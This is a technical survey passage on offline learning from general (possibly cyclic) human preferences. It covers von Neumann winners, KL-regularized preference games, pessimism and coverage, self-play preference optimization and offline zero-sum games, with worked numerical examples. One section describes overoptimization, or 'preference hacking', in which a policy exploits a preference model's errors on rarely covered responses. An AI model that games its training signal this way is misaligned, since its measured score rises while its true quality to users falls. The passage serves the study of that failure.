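# Pessimism and coverage for offline learning from general preferences

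## Preference games and learning from a fixed dataset

Offline learning from general preferences means training a policy from a fixed collection of comparisons, each recording which of two responses a person preferred, without gathering any more. A policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt; a language model is one example. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to fit a reward model that assigns each response a single score, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Learning from general preferences does not reduce the comparisons to scores. The goal is instead to find a policy that no other policy beats on average.

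Without a score, it isn't obvious what "best" means when preferences form a cycle, but game theory provides a definition. Learning from a fixed dataset is the harder problem, because training can move the policy toward responses that the data barely cover.

### Preferences without a score

The basic object is the preference function. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a random person prefers y to y′. One of the two has to win, so P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1, and a response ties with its own copy at 1/2. A general preference model assumes nothing more than this. (Where only one prompt matters, x drops out of the notation.)

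Most RLHF rests on a special case, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a scalar reward r(y) and that

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under this formula, y beats y′ more than half the time exactly when r(y) > r(y′). A cycle is impossible because it would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The model also restricts preferences that contain no cycle, because odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with probability 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and B beats C with probability 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3), then the model implies that A beats C with probability of about 0.95 (odds of 21 to 1), even if people's actual preference between A and C is different.

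Psychologists have long disputed whether individual people have cyclic preferences; Amos Tversky published *Intransitivity of Preferences* in 1969. Pooling people's preferences can create a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people. The first ranks three responses y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst, the second ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁, so a person picked at random holds each preference in the cycle with probability 2/3.

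It is much less clear how common such cycles are in real alignment data. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that Bradley–Terry reward models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice, but noisy labels alone could produce that figure. Their more informative comparison trained two models from the same LLaMA3-8B model on the same data. A preference model that reads both responses together got 94.8% of the reasoning items on the RewardBench test right, against 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. On ordinary chat, the reward model was marginally ahead, 99.4% to 98.9%. On summaries of Reddit posts, Munos and colleagues found a smaller gap, about 0.78 to 0.76 in favor of the preference model. These results are evidence that the more flexible model can fit better, but only weak evidence of cycles,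 since a model that reads both responses together may just be better at spotting differences between them.

### The von Neumann winner

To compare policies instead of single responses, draw a prompt, draw one response from each policy, and record which wins. The average is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that policy π beats policy π′. Now let two players each choose a policy, the first receiving P(π ≻ π′) and the second receiving the remainder, P(π′ ≻ π). A von Neumann winner is a policy that solves

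max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

It wins at least half the time on average against every other policy, and it usually has to randomize to manage this.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner." In a dueling bandit, a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees only which one won, as when a search engine interleaves two rankings and records the clicks. Most earlier work assumed a Condorcet winner, a single action that beats all the others, but there is none when the actions beat each other in a cycle. A von Neumann winner always exists. Let v be the best win rate the first player can guarantee with randomized play. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also guarantee v, which limits the first to at most 1 − v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2. To handle context (the prompt, for a language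 model), Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as a single action in a much larger game and apply the same argument.

The idea appeared decades earlier in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to Germain Kreweras and to Peter Fishburn, who developed it under the name maximal lotteries. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a third name, minimax winner, for the same solution. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery puts all its weight on that option. If not, the solution is still unique for almost every set of win rates, though exact ties can allow several.

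The running example is a cycle in which A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The von Neumann winner plays A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. Each entry in the table is a win rate for the policy in that row.

| Policy | against A | against B | against C | worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
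| Always B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Always C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Von Neumann winner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first entry of the last row, for instance, is (2/7)(0.5) + (1/7)(0.1) + (4/7)(0.6) = 3.5/7 = 0.5. The other two entries are also 0.5, so the policy ties with each response and therefore with every mixture of them. C gets the most weight, even though its own victory is the narrowest, because only B beats C, and A beats B so heavily that playing B often is a bad strategy for an opponent.

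Given unlimited data and a free choice of reward for each response, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, as Halpern and colleagues show. A response's Borda score is its probability of beating a random response from the distribution that generated the comparisons. For this cycle, a uniform distribution gives scores of 0.60 for A, 0.47 for C and 0.43 for B. A reward maximizer then always produces A, even though C beats A 60% of the time. If the distribution is instead 80% C, 10% A and 10% B, then B has the top score, 0.62, and a reward maximizer produces only B, which loses to A 90% of the time. People's preferences are identical in the two cases. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model fails to describe the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy generated the data. The true preference function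 and the von Neumann winner don't depend on that policy.

Gölz and colleagues also give an argument from welfare, which Halpern and colleagues survey. It assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with a sharpness s, where a large s means that people nearly always pick what they like better. A policy is judged by the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the policy's own average utility, in the worst population consistent with the pooled win rates. For the von Neumann winner, this ratio is at most about s/2 when s is large, and no rule that uses a single anonymous comparison from each person can do better. For a policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward without a penalty, the ratio is at least about s, and the known upper bound is of order s².

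The von Neumann winner also has weaknesses. Adding an exact copy of a response does it no harm, but adding a near-copy can change the lottery however close the copy is, which is a problem when any answer has thousands of paraphrases. The winner can also react sharply to small errors. With two responses, it jumps from one to the other as soon as the win rate crosses 1/2. Munos and colleagues present smoothness as an advantage of the equilibrium, but the equilibrium is not always smooth. It is in their example, a three-way cycle where a slight shift in the population moves the equilibrium slightly but makes the reward maximizer jump from one response to another.

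### The regularized game

One remedy is to penalize each player for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over prompts and over responses from π. Munos and colleagues define the game that most later work adopts:

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − η⁻¹ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + η⁻¹ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

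The first player maximizes J and the second minimizes it, so each is penalized for its own departure from the reference policy. A large η makes the penalty weak. Munos and colleagues write τ for the penalty's strength, so their τ is 1/η. They include the penalty mainly because a preference model is likely to be most accurate near the policy that supplied its training data. A developer may also want to stay close to a model already known to be safe.

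This game has exactly one equilibrium, even when the unregularized game has several. Against a fixed opponent, a player's payoff is a linear function of its own policy minus a strictly convex penalty, so only one policy maximizes it. In a constant-sum game, players can swap policies between equilibria, so if (π₁, π₂) and (π̃₁, π̃₂) are both equilibria, then π₁ and π̃₁ are both best responses to π₂. Since π₂ has only one best response, π₁ and π̃₁ are the same policy. The equilibrium is also symmetric, because swapping the players' roles produces an equilibrium and there is only one. Both players therefore use the same policy, called the regularized Nash policy, π⋆.

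Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness differently. They add together the conditions that two candidate equilibria would have to satisfy. Because the two win probabilities for any pair sum to 1, all the preference terms cancel, leaving a sum of KL divergences between the candidates that is zero only if the candidates are the same.

The best response to an opponent π′ has an explicit form, a softmax:

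π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(η P(y ≻ π′ | x)) / Z(x),

where P(y ≻ π′ | x) is the chance that y beats a random response from π′ and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. In words, take the reference policy and tilt it toward responses that do well against this opponent. The regularized Nash policy is the one that reproduces itself when it serves as its own opponent. In the running example, with a uniform reference policy, solving that condition for η = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.37, 0.31 and 0.33 for A, B and C, barely different from the reference. At η = 10 they are about 0.43, 0.15 and 0.42. As η grows further they approach 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. At η = 10 the policy still loses a little in raw win rate, with 48% against an opponent who always plays A, because that opponent would pay a KL penalty that the raw win rate ignores.

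Since P lies between 0 and 1, the softmax also limits a best-response policy to making any response at most e^η times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This factor is about 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10, so the bound is loose unless the penalty is strong.

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the regularized game does not reduce to ordinary RLHF. Munos and colleagues construct three responses with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that play the first response twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest average reward mixes the first two responses, yet the third response beats that mixture with probability 50/99, slightly more than half. A KL penalty can impose a soft version of such a constraint, so the two objectives can favor different policies even when preferences are transitive. Ye and colleagues note that the objectives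 would agree if the payoff were the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, because the log-odds are the difference between two rewards and the game splits into two separate maximizations.

The measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap. For a pair of policies it is

DualGap(π₁, π₂) = max over π of J(π, π₂) − min over π′ of J(π₁, π′),

that is, how much the two players together could gain by switching to best responses. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, state the key property, which is that the gap is never negative and is zero only at equilibrium. When both players use the same policy π, symmetry makes the gap twice the shortfall 1/2 − min J(π, π′). Without a KL penalty, always playing A in the running example has a gap of 0.2, always playing B has a gap of 0.8, and the von Neumann winner has a gap of 0. Some theorems bound the duality gap and others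 bound the shortfall of one player, so their constants can differ by a factor of two without any difference in substance.

### One dataset and no further questions

So far we have assumed that P is known. In the offline problem, the learner doesn't know P and has only n records (xᵢ, yᵢ, yᵢ′, zᵢ). The prompt xᵢ comes from a fixed distribution, and the two responses come from a behavior policy π_b, which may be the reference policy or another model. The label zᵢ is one noisy vote, equal to 1 with probability P(yᵢ ≻ yᵢ′ | xᵢ) and 0 otherwise. Unlike in the dueling bandit problem, the learner can't choose which pairs to compare.

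The learner then fits a preference model P̂ by maximum likelihood. From a class of candidate functions, all obeying the rule that the two win probabilities sum to 1, it picks the one that maximizes

Σᵢ [ zᵢ log P̂(yᵢ ≻ yᵢ′ | xᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log P̂(yᵢ′ ≻ yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

The theory usually assumes that the class is finite and contains the true P. Assuming a finite class simplifies the proofs and can be relaxed, but assuming that the class contains P is a substantive restriction. In practice, a neural network defines the class. Munos and colleagues prompted a language model to say which of two summaries was better, turned one of its output values into a probability with a sigmoid, and trained the model on 92,820 human comparisons.

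Solving the game with P̂ in place of P is risky, as Ye and colleagues explain, because maximum likelihood makes P̂ accurate on average over pairs that π_b tends to produce but does not guarantee accuracy on a pair that π_b almost never produces. In the cycle example, suppose the dataset has a thousand comparisons of A with B, a thousand of B with C, and three of A with C. People prefer C to A with probability 0.6, but at least two of the three comparisons will favor A about 35% of the time. Then the fitted model has A beating both B and C, the cycle disappears, and the unregularized equilibrium of the fitted game is to always play A. Adding a million more comparisons of A with B would not correct this error.

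The mistake is bad luck with three responses, but it becomes close to systematic with the vast number open to a language model, because P̂ will overrate some of the rare ones and optimization favors whatever has the highest estimated win rate. The policy's score under P̂ then keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. This is called overoptimization, or preference hacking when the score comes from a preference model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from ordinary overfitting because the difficulty is counterfactual, meaning that the learner has to judge responses that the data don't adequately cover.

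One argument for preference models, made by Munos and colleagues, is that they depend much less than reward models on the policy that generated the data. This is correct for every pair that policy can produce if the data is unlimited and the model is perfectly flexible. With a finite dataset, they acknowledge, preference models still depend on the policy, because their accuracy for a given pair depends on how much data lies near that pair.

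### The benchmark from scalar rewards

For scalar rewards, theorists know a good answer to this difficulty, and it sets the standard for preference games. The answer is pessimism: judge each policy by the worst value that is consistent with the data, and choose the policy whose worst value is highest. Take one prompt and a dataset of 1,000 pairs, hence 2,000 sampled responses. The behavior policy produces a response G half the time and a response R once in a thousand draws, so G appears about 1,000 times and R about twice. Say that the estimated rewards, measured against some common baseline response, are 0.80 ± 0.03 for G and 0.95 ± 0.70 for R. A greedy learner picks R. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends, 0.77 and 0.25, and picks G. If R is truly better, the pessimistic learner misses out, but it never stakes everything on two lucky comparisons. The coverage coefficient puts a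 number on the difference between the two responses. Huang and colleagues define it as

C(π) = average of π(y | x)/π_b(y | x) over responses y from π,

which is 1/0.5 = 2 for the policy that always plays G and 1/0.001 = 1,000 for the policy that always plays R. It measures how much an estimation error on the data can grow under π.

The proof that pessimism works is short. Write V(π) for the true average reward of π and L(π) for its pessimistic value, so that L(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy with high probability. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest L, and let π° be any policy to compare it with. Then

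V(π°) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π°) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π°) − L(π°).

The first step holds because L never overestimates, and the second because π̂ maximizes L. The right side contains only the estimation error for π°, so errors about other policies don't affect the bound, including errors about R and everything else the data barely cover. A guarantee of this kind needs only single-policy coverage, meaning that the data must cover the policy one hopes to match but no others. The behavior policy has a coefficient of 1, so taking it as π° also shows that the result can't be much worse than the policy that produced the data. A greedy learner lacks this protection because its guarantee generally depends on the largest coefficient among all the policies it might choose, which is at least 1,000 in the example.

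Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the difference exists for Bradley–Terry data when the reward is linear in d known features. Maximum likelihood estimates the reward parameters with an error of order √(d/n), measured in a norm defined by the data. But for every n > 1, there are instances where the policy that greedily maximizes the estimated reward has an expected reward at least 0.1 below the optimum. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic version of the estimator yields a policy whose gap to the optimum shrinks at a rate of order √(d/n), so the greedy policy's failure is not due to a lack of information in the dataset.

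The last step of the argument carries over less easily to a preference game. A policy's value is its result against the strongest opponent, so the estimation error for π⋆ includes errors about whatever that opponent might play, and data that cover π⋆ well may contain almost none of those responses. Results in offline game theory therefore usually assume unilateral coverage, meaning data on every pairing in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other plays anything. Ye and colleagues apply pessimism in this setting by taking the worst case over a version space, the set of preference functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.

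## Turning a preference game into reinforcement learning with a scalar reward

Finding the von Neumann winner among three responses takes a few lines of algebra. A language model can write too many responses to list, so the equilibrium has to be found by training. Reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms can train language models, but they need a scalar reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to supply one, both when the comparisons come from an underlying reward and when no such reward exists.

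Their setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). A learner acts for H steps, and each action moves it to a new state with probabilities it doesn't know in advance. The sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and a trajectory is a finished response. The learner never observes a reward, but it can produce two trajectories and have a person compare them. Wang and colleagues separately count the samples (trajectories the learner produces) and queries (comparisons people make) that learning requires.

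### When a reward exists

Suppose first that P(τ ≻ τ′) = σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)) for some reward r and a known increasing function σ, such as the Bradley–Terry sigmoid. Wang and colleagues place an interface between the people and an ordinary RL algorithm. The interface stores every reward function that fits the answers so far, along with one fixed trajectory τ₀ for comparison. When the algorithm needs a reward for τ, the interface checks how much r(τ) − r(τ₀) varies across the stored functions. If it varies little, the interface returns the value from any of them without asking anyone. If it varies more, people compare τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface inverts σ to turn the share of wins into a reward difference. Under Bradley–Terry, for example, a 73% win rate means a difference of 1. The interface then discards the functions that no longer fit.

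The theorem covers any RL algorithm that finds a policy within ε of optimal from C samples, even when each reward is off by up to g. With the interface, the algorithm still needs only C samples, and the number of queries is at most of order

d² / (α² g²),

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, roughly the number of times a learner can be badly wrong before the data pin the function down. For rewards linear in k known features, it is about k. The square appears because the stored functions can disagree about d times, and each disagreement takes a number of comparisons that itself grows with d. The constant α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. The theorem also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward.

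A small slope α can make the bound very large. If a response's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the sigmoid has α ≈ 0.2 and 1/α² is about 26. If totals range up to 10, 1/α² is about 500 million, because people almost always prefer the better of two very unequal responses, so their answers give little information about the size of the difference. Wang and colleagues list this exponential growth as an open problem. They also stress that the number of queries doesn't scale with the number of samples, which is true of the formula but doesn't always mean that few queries are needed. The interface saves people's time when the reward is much simpler than the environment. In an MDP with S states and A actions, however, their bounds are H³SA/ε² samples and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) queries, so the query bound is larger by a factor of SA/(Hα²).

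Knowing σ also matters. Suppose people always prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these answers, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between outcomes 1 and 3 is worse than outcome 2 under the first set of rewards and better under the second, and more comparisons of single outcomes can't show which set is right. Noisy answers don't help if σ is unknown. Wang and colleagues give win rates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903 that two different σ fit equally well, with opposite conclusions about a gamble. (The paper prints the gamble's two probabilities in the wrong order. They should be 0.61 on the best outcome and 0.39 on the worst for the conclusions to differ.) A preference game avoids this problem because its payoff is the win probability.

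### When no reward exists

The interface compares trajectories only with τ₀, so it can fail on a cycle without any sign of trouble. In the running example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose each response can be given any reward. The response that beats τ₀ then gets the highest reward, so the learner always ends up with C when τ₀ is A, A when τ₀ is B, and B when τ₀ is C.

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues therefore look for the von Neumann winner using a Markov game, which is an MDP with two players. Each player acts in an independent copy of the original MDP and can't affect the other's copy. The payoff at the end is P(τ ≻ τ′). Each policy may depend only on the history of its own copy, which prevents the second player from seeing that the first player is producing A and responding with C. Under this restriction, both policies in any Nash equilibrium of the game are von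 Neumann winners of the original problem.

Giving each player a scalar reward lets existing reinforcement learning algorithms handle a preference game. The simplest case is a preference that depends only on the final state, as when a person judges a cleaning robot by how the kitchen looks afterwards. In each round, both players produce a trajectory and a person compares the two final states. One player receives the label z as its last reward and the other receives 1 − z, with zero reward at every earlier step. When one player's policy changes, the other's reward function changes, so each player can run an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, where the transition probabilities stay fixed but an adversary may choose a new reward function every round. The standard performance measure for these algorithms is regret, the total reward of the best fixed policy in hindsight minus the learner's total reward.

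Suppose the algorithm's regret after T rounds is at most b·T^(1−c) with probability 1 − δ, for some c between 0 and 1. Then

T = (4b/ε)^(1/c)

rounds are enough for a duality gap of at most ε, with probability 1 − 2δ. The output is a uniform mixture of all the policies that the first player used. Since each round takes one comparison, T also counts the queries. For a finite MDP, a known algorithm gives T of order S²AH³/ε². For linear MDPs, whose transitions and rewards are linear in k known features, Wang and colleagues obtain k⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷. Halving ε multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 128.

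A language model meets the final-state condition automatically, since its final state contains the whole response. But S then counts every possible text, so the finite bound is useless. For preferences over whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use an optimistic algorithm whose sample bound depends on the complexity of the model classes instead:

(d_P · N · ln|𝒫| + d_M · ln|ℳ|) / ε².

Here 𝒫 and ℳ are the classes of candidate transition models and preference functions, d_P and d_M are their eluder-type dimensions, and N is the number of exploratory policies per round. For a language model, only the second term matters, because the transitions are known: each step appends a token to the text.

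Like the offline method of Ye and colleagues, this algorithm keeps a version space, but one that includes transition models as well as preference functions. It picks the policy with the best guaranteed win rate under the most favorable model in the set, then the opponent that does best against that policy under the model most favorable to the opponent. People compare the two policies' outputs, and if the models disagree about that pair, the answer helps eliminate some of them. Optimism works here because the learner can check its guesses, which an offline learner can't do.

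### One learner playing itself

Wang and colleagues left open whether finding a von Neumann winner could be reduced to RL with a single player. Swamy, Dann and colleagues came close in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), trains one policy, although its reward changes as the policy does. In round t, the reward of a response is its average win rate against the current policy:

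r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t).

This is a Borda score, like the one that determines a Bradley–Terry model's ranking, except that the opponents come from the current policy instead of whatever policy produced the dataset. The score's dependence on the comparison distribution makes a fixed reward model unreliable under general preferences, but it also moves SPO toward equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest that ordinary RLHF might also find the von Neumann winner on average if developers kept collecting comparisons from the current policy and refitted the reward model often enough.

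They prove their result by starting two identical learners from the same policy and showing that they never diverge, so one of them is redundant. Symmetry also allows a more direct argument. Let Reg(T) be a bound on the learner's regret after T rounds. By definition, every policy π satisfies

Σ_t P(π ≻ π_t) − Σ_t P(π_t ≻ π_t) ≤ Reg(T).

A policy beats its own copy exactly half the time, so the second sum is T/2. Now let π̄ be the mixture that picks one of the T rounds at random and samples from that round's policy. Win rates average over the opponent's choices, so the first sum is T·P(π ≻ π̄). Dividing by T gives

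P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + Reg(T)/T for every π.

No opponent can beat π̄ by more than the average regret, Reg(T)/T, and the duality gap is at most 2·Reg(T)/T. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret goes to zero as T grows, so any no-regret algorithm also brings the duality gap to zero.

A standard choice is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, which updates the policy by

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(λ r_t(y)),

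where λ is a step size. Swamy and colleagues bound the gap for a version of this update. Measured in win probability and treating a whole response as one action, their bound is 4√(ln N / T) for N possible responses. With three responses, about 1,760 rounds guarantee a gap of 0.1. With all 100-token texts from a vocabulary of 50,000 (about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them), the figure is about 1.7 million. That is remarkably few for such a large game, but it assumes the learner sees the exact win rate of every response in every round.

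The method still works if the learner sees only one comparison per round. It divides the observed outcome by the probability of drawing that response, which keeps the estimated rewards correct on average. The gap still shrinks like 1/√T, but the constant grows roughly with the square root of N instead of its logarithm. The rate improves to 1/T when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin and no other matchup is more lopsided. That bound is proportional to the number of policies, so it too is of little use for a language model without further structure.

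### The reward moves with the policy

The running example starts from a uniform policy, so the first rewards are the Borda scores for a uniform distribution. The table shows four rounds of multiplicative weights with λ = 5, a far larger step than the theorem allows, chosen so that the changes in the policy are easy to see.

| Round | Probability of A, B, C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
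|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.513, 0.223, 0.264 | 0.563 | 0.347 | 0.507 |
| 3 | 0.651, 0.096, 0.252 | 0.513 | 0.290 | 0.546 |
| 4 | 0.665, 0.032, 0.303 | 0.483 | 0.295 | 0.560 |

A starts with the highest reward because it beats B by a wide margin. As the policy shifts toward A, B becomes rare and A wins less often. By round 3, C has the highest reward because it beats A. Once C is common enough, B's reward rises again. A fixed reward model would have kept the first row's rewards and pushed the policy all the way to A.

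The individual policies never settle down. In this example the von Neumann winner w ties with every policy, so its average reward is 1/2 in each round. One update therefore changes KL(w ‖ π_t) by

log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(λ r_t(y)) − λ/2.

The current policy's average reward is also 1/2, and by Jensen's inequality the expression is at least zero. It is positive unless all three rewards are equal. So each policy is further from w than the one before, even though the mixture π̄ approaches equilibrium when the steps are small.

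*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends reporting the last policy when the opponent is fixed and the average policy in self-play, and treats mixing up the two as a methodological error. But with language models, the average policy is awkward for anyone who wants to deploy a single model, since sampling from it means storing every checkpoint and choosing one at random. The practical version of SPO returns the policy that did best on validation data, a choice the theorem above does not cover.

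Later reductions try to make the last policy good enough. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) converts a learning method whose average converges into another whose last policy converges. Applied to an optimistic form of multiplicative weights, the conversion gives a last-policy error of order log N / T. In a preference game, such a conversion can exploit the linearity of win rates. If the learner plays the running average π̄_t of some underlying policies π_t, it can recover the reward it needs from

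P(y ≻ π_t) = t·P(y ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1)·P(y ≻ π̄_{t−1}).

This has no downside when the win rates are exact, but when they are estimated, the factor t also multiplies their errors. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) instead proves linear convergence for optimistic multiplicative weights with no regularizer, meaning that the error eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. These results make the equilibrium easier to compute when the win rates are available, but they don't address how to obtain the win rates.

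### From win rates to a training signal

For a language model, SPO samples several responses to each prompt, has a person or a preference model compare them, and rewards each response with its share of wins against the others. Any RL algorithm can then use these rewards. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, replace the RL step with a regression. If the multiplicative update were exact, any two responses would satisfy

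log [π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] − log [π_{t+1}(y′)/π_t(y′)] = λ (r_t(y) − r_t(y′)),

because the normalizing constant cancels. REBEL fits the new policy to this equation by least squares. The method was designed for ordinary rewards, and Gao and colleagues say that it extends to intransitive preferences. With the win-rate reward in place of r_t, it becomes an implementation of SPO. Their guarantee is that REBEL competes with any policy that the collected data cover, so coverage matters even for a learner that gathers new data as it trains. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) are other self-play methods built for language models.

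Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks and small discrete problems, not on language models. With three options and cyclic preferences pooled from three populations, SPO came very close to the von Neumann winner, while the baseline, which repeatedly refitted a reward model during training, usually settled on one option. When a true reward determined the comparisons, SPO matched or beat the baseline. When the experimenters flipped some labels at random, SPO did about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because it had no fitted model to average out the noise. Both methods could obtain new comparisons throughout training.

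### The same reduction with a fixed dataset

The reward interface makes a query when its stored functions disagree. An offline learner can't make queries, so in those cases the interface has no principled value to return. SPO needs the win rate of every response it samples against the current policy, and it soon produces pairs that nobody has compared. Swamy and colleagues describe a workaround in which SPO runs on a preference model P̂, fitted to the dataset, as though P̂ were the true preference function. They didn't test it, and they name uncertainty in learned preference functions as a problem for future work.

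The no-regret argument still goes through, but now it applies to P̂. Adding and subtracting the fitted win rate gives

P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + Reg(T)/T + [P(π ≻ π̄) − P̂(π ≻ π̄)].

More training shrinks the second term but doesn't change the last one, which is the preference model's error on matchups between π̄ and an opponent whose responses can be arbitrarily rare in the dataset.

Suppose that A won two of its only three comparisons with C in the earlier dataset, so P̂ gives A a 0.67 chance of beating C instead of the true 0.4. If P̂ is accurate on the other pairs, the fitted rewards against a uniform opponent are 0.69 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.38 for C, which makes C's reward 0.09 too low. This error grows as training moves the policy toward A, because more of C's matchups are against A, where P̂ is wrong. Once the policy always plays A, C's fitted reward is 0.33 and its true reward is 0.60. Self-play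 therefore settles on A, which solves the estimated game exactly but has a duality gap of 0.2 in the true game.

Using a scalar reward doesn't provide the single-policy guarantee, because each policy creates its own reward function, and estimating that function requires data on that policy's matchups.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate a related weakness of methods like direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The task is to complete "The ___ orbits around the ___", and the dataset ranks "Moon, Earth" above "Moon, Sun". Consider two policies that occasionally write "Earth" in the first blank. One always puts "Earth" in the second blank, and the other puts "Sun" there whenever the first word was "Earth". Both fit the dataset equally well, because it has no sentence that begins with "Earth", yet the first policy will sometimes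 write that the Earth orbits the Earth. Running SPO on a fitted preference model would fix this only if the preference model happened to generalize correctly to such sentences. Swamy and colleagues also found some indirect evidence that old comparisons are a handicap, since the baseline's performance consistently fell when they froze its reward model partway through training. But that test used a reward model on control tasks, and they ran no matching test with a frozen preference model.

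A pessimistic reward, which gives each response the lowest win rate that the data allow, can favor the wrong policy in a game. If C wins one of three comparisons with A, a 95% interval for its chance of beating A runs from about 0.01 to 0.91. Against a policy that always plays A, the pessimistic reward of C is then 0.01, while A gets 0.5 for tying with itself, so self-play stays at A. The low estimate is meant to keep the learner from relying on C, but it also understates the risk that an opponent might play C. A cautious evaluation of A must use the upper end of the interval, where C beats A 91% of the time.

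The learner therefore needs low estimates of its own chances and high estimates of its opponent's, which breaks the symmetry behind SPO. The lower limits for A against C and for C against A add up to about 0.1, not 1, so one policy can't play both sides with the same cautious reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar limit on symmetric self-play when players care about risk as well as average win rate. Self-play is still enough if preferences are constant-sum and both players share a suitable risk measure, but not if one is risk-averse and the other risk-seeking.

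## Offline zero-sum games and the need for unilateral coverage

Suppose two players each choose action 1 or action 2, and a tie counts as half a win. In game X, action 1 always beats action 2. In game Y, action 2 always beats action 1. In a dataset of a million rounds, both players chose 1 in half the rounds and both chose 2 in the other half, so every round was a tie. At the equilibrium of game X both players choose 1, and at the equilibrium of game Y both choose 2. The dataset therefore has half a million records of each equilibrium, but we can't tell from it which game they were playing.

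*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair of games to prove that single-policy coverage, which is enough for a scalar reward, is not enough for a game. Suppose the learner has the first player choose action 1 with probability p and the second with probability q. The duality gap is then 1 − (p + q)/2 in game X and (p + q)/2 in game Y. The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more for any p and q, however many rounds of the same kind the learner sees. The learner would need to see what happens when only one player switches actions.

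### One missing pair

*When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves that leaving out even one such switch can make the equilibrium impossible to learn. The paper studies Markov games in which two players act at the same time over H steps and both actions affect the next state. The first player tries to maximize the total reward and the second tries to minimize it. The counterexample has only one step, and the table shows the first player's payoff.

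| First player's action | Second player chooses 1 | Second player chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

The dataset never contains the pair (2, 1) and contains the other three pairs in equal numbers. If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is (1, 1), because by switching, the first player would lower the payoff from 0.25 to 0 and the second would raise it to 0.5. If the missing payoff is 1, the equilibrium is (2, 2), because by switching, the first player would lower the payoff from 0.75 to 0.5 and the second would raise it to 1. With p and q as before, the duality gap is at least 1/2 − (p + q)/4 in the first game and at least (p + q)/4 in the second. These bounds sum to 1/2, so every pair of policies has a gap of at least 1/4 in at least one of the two games.

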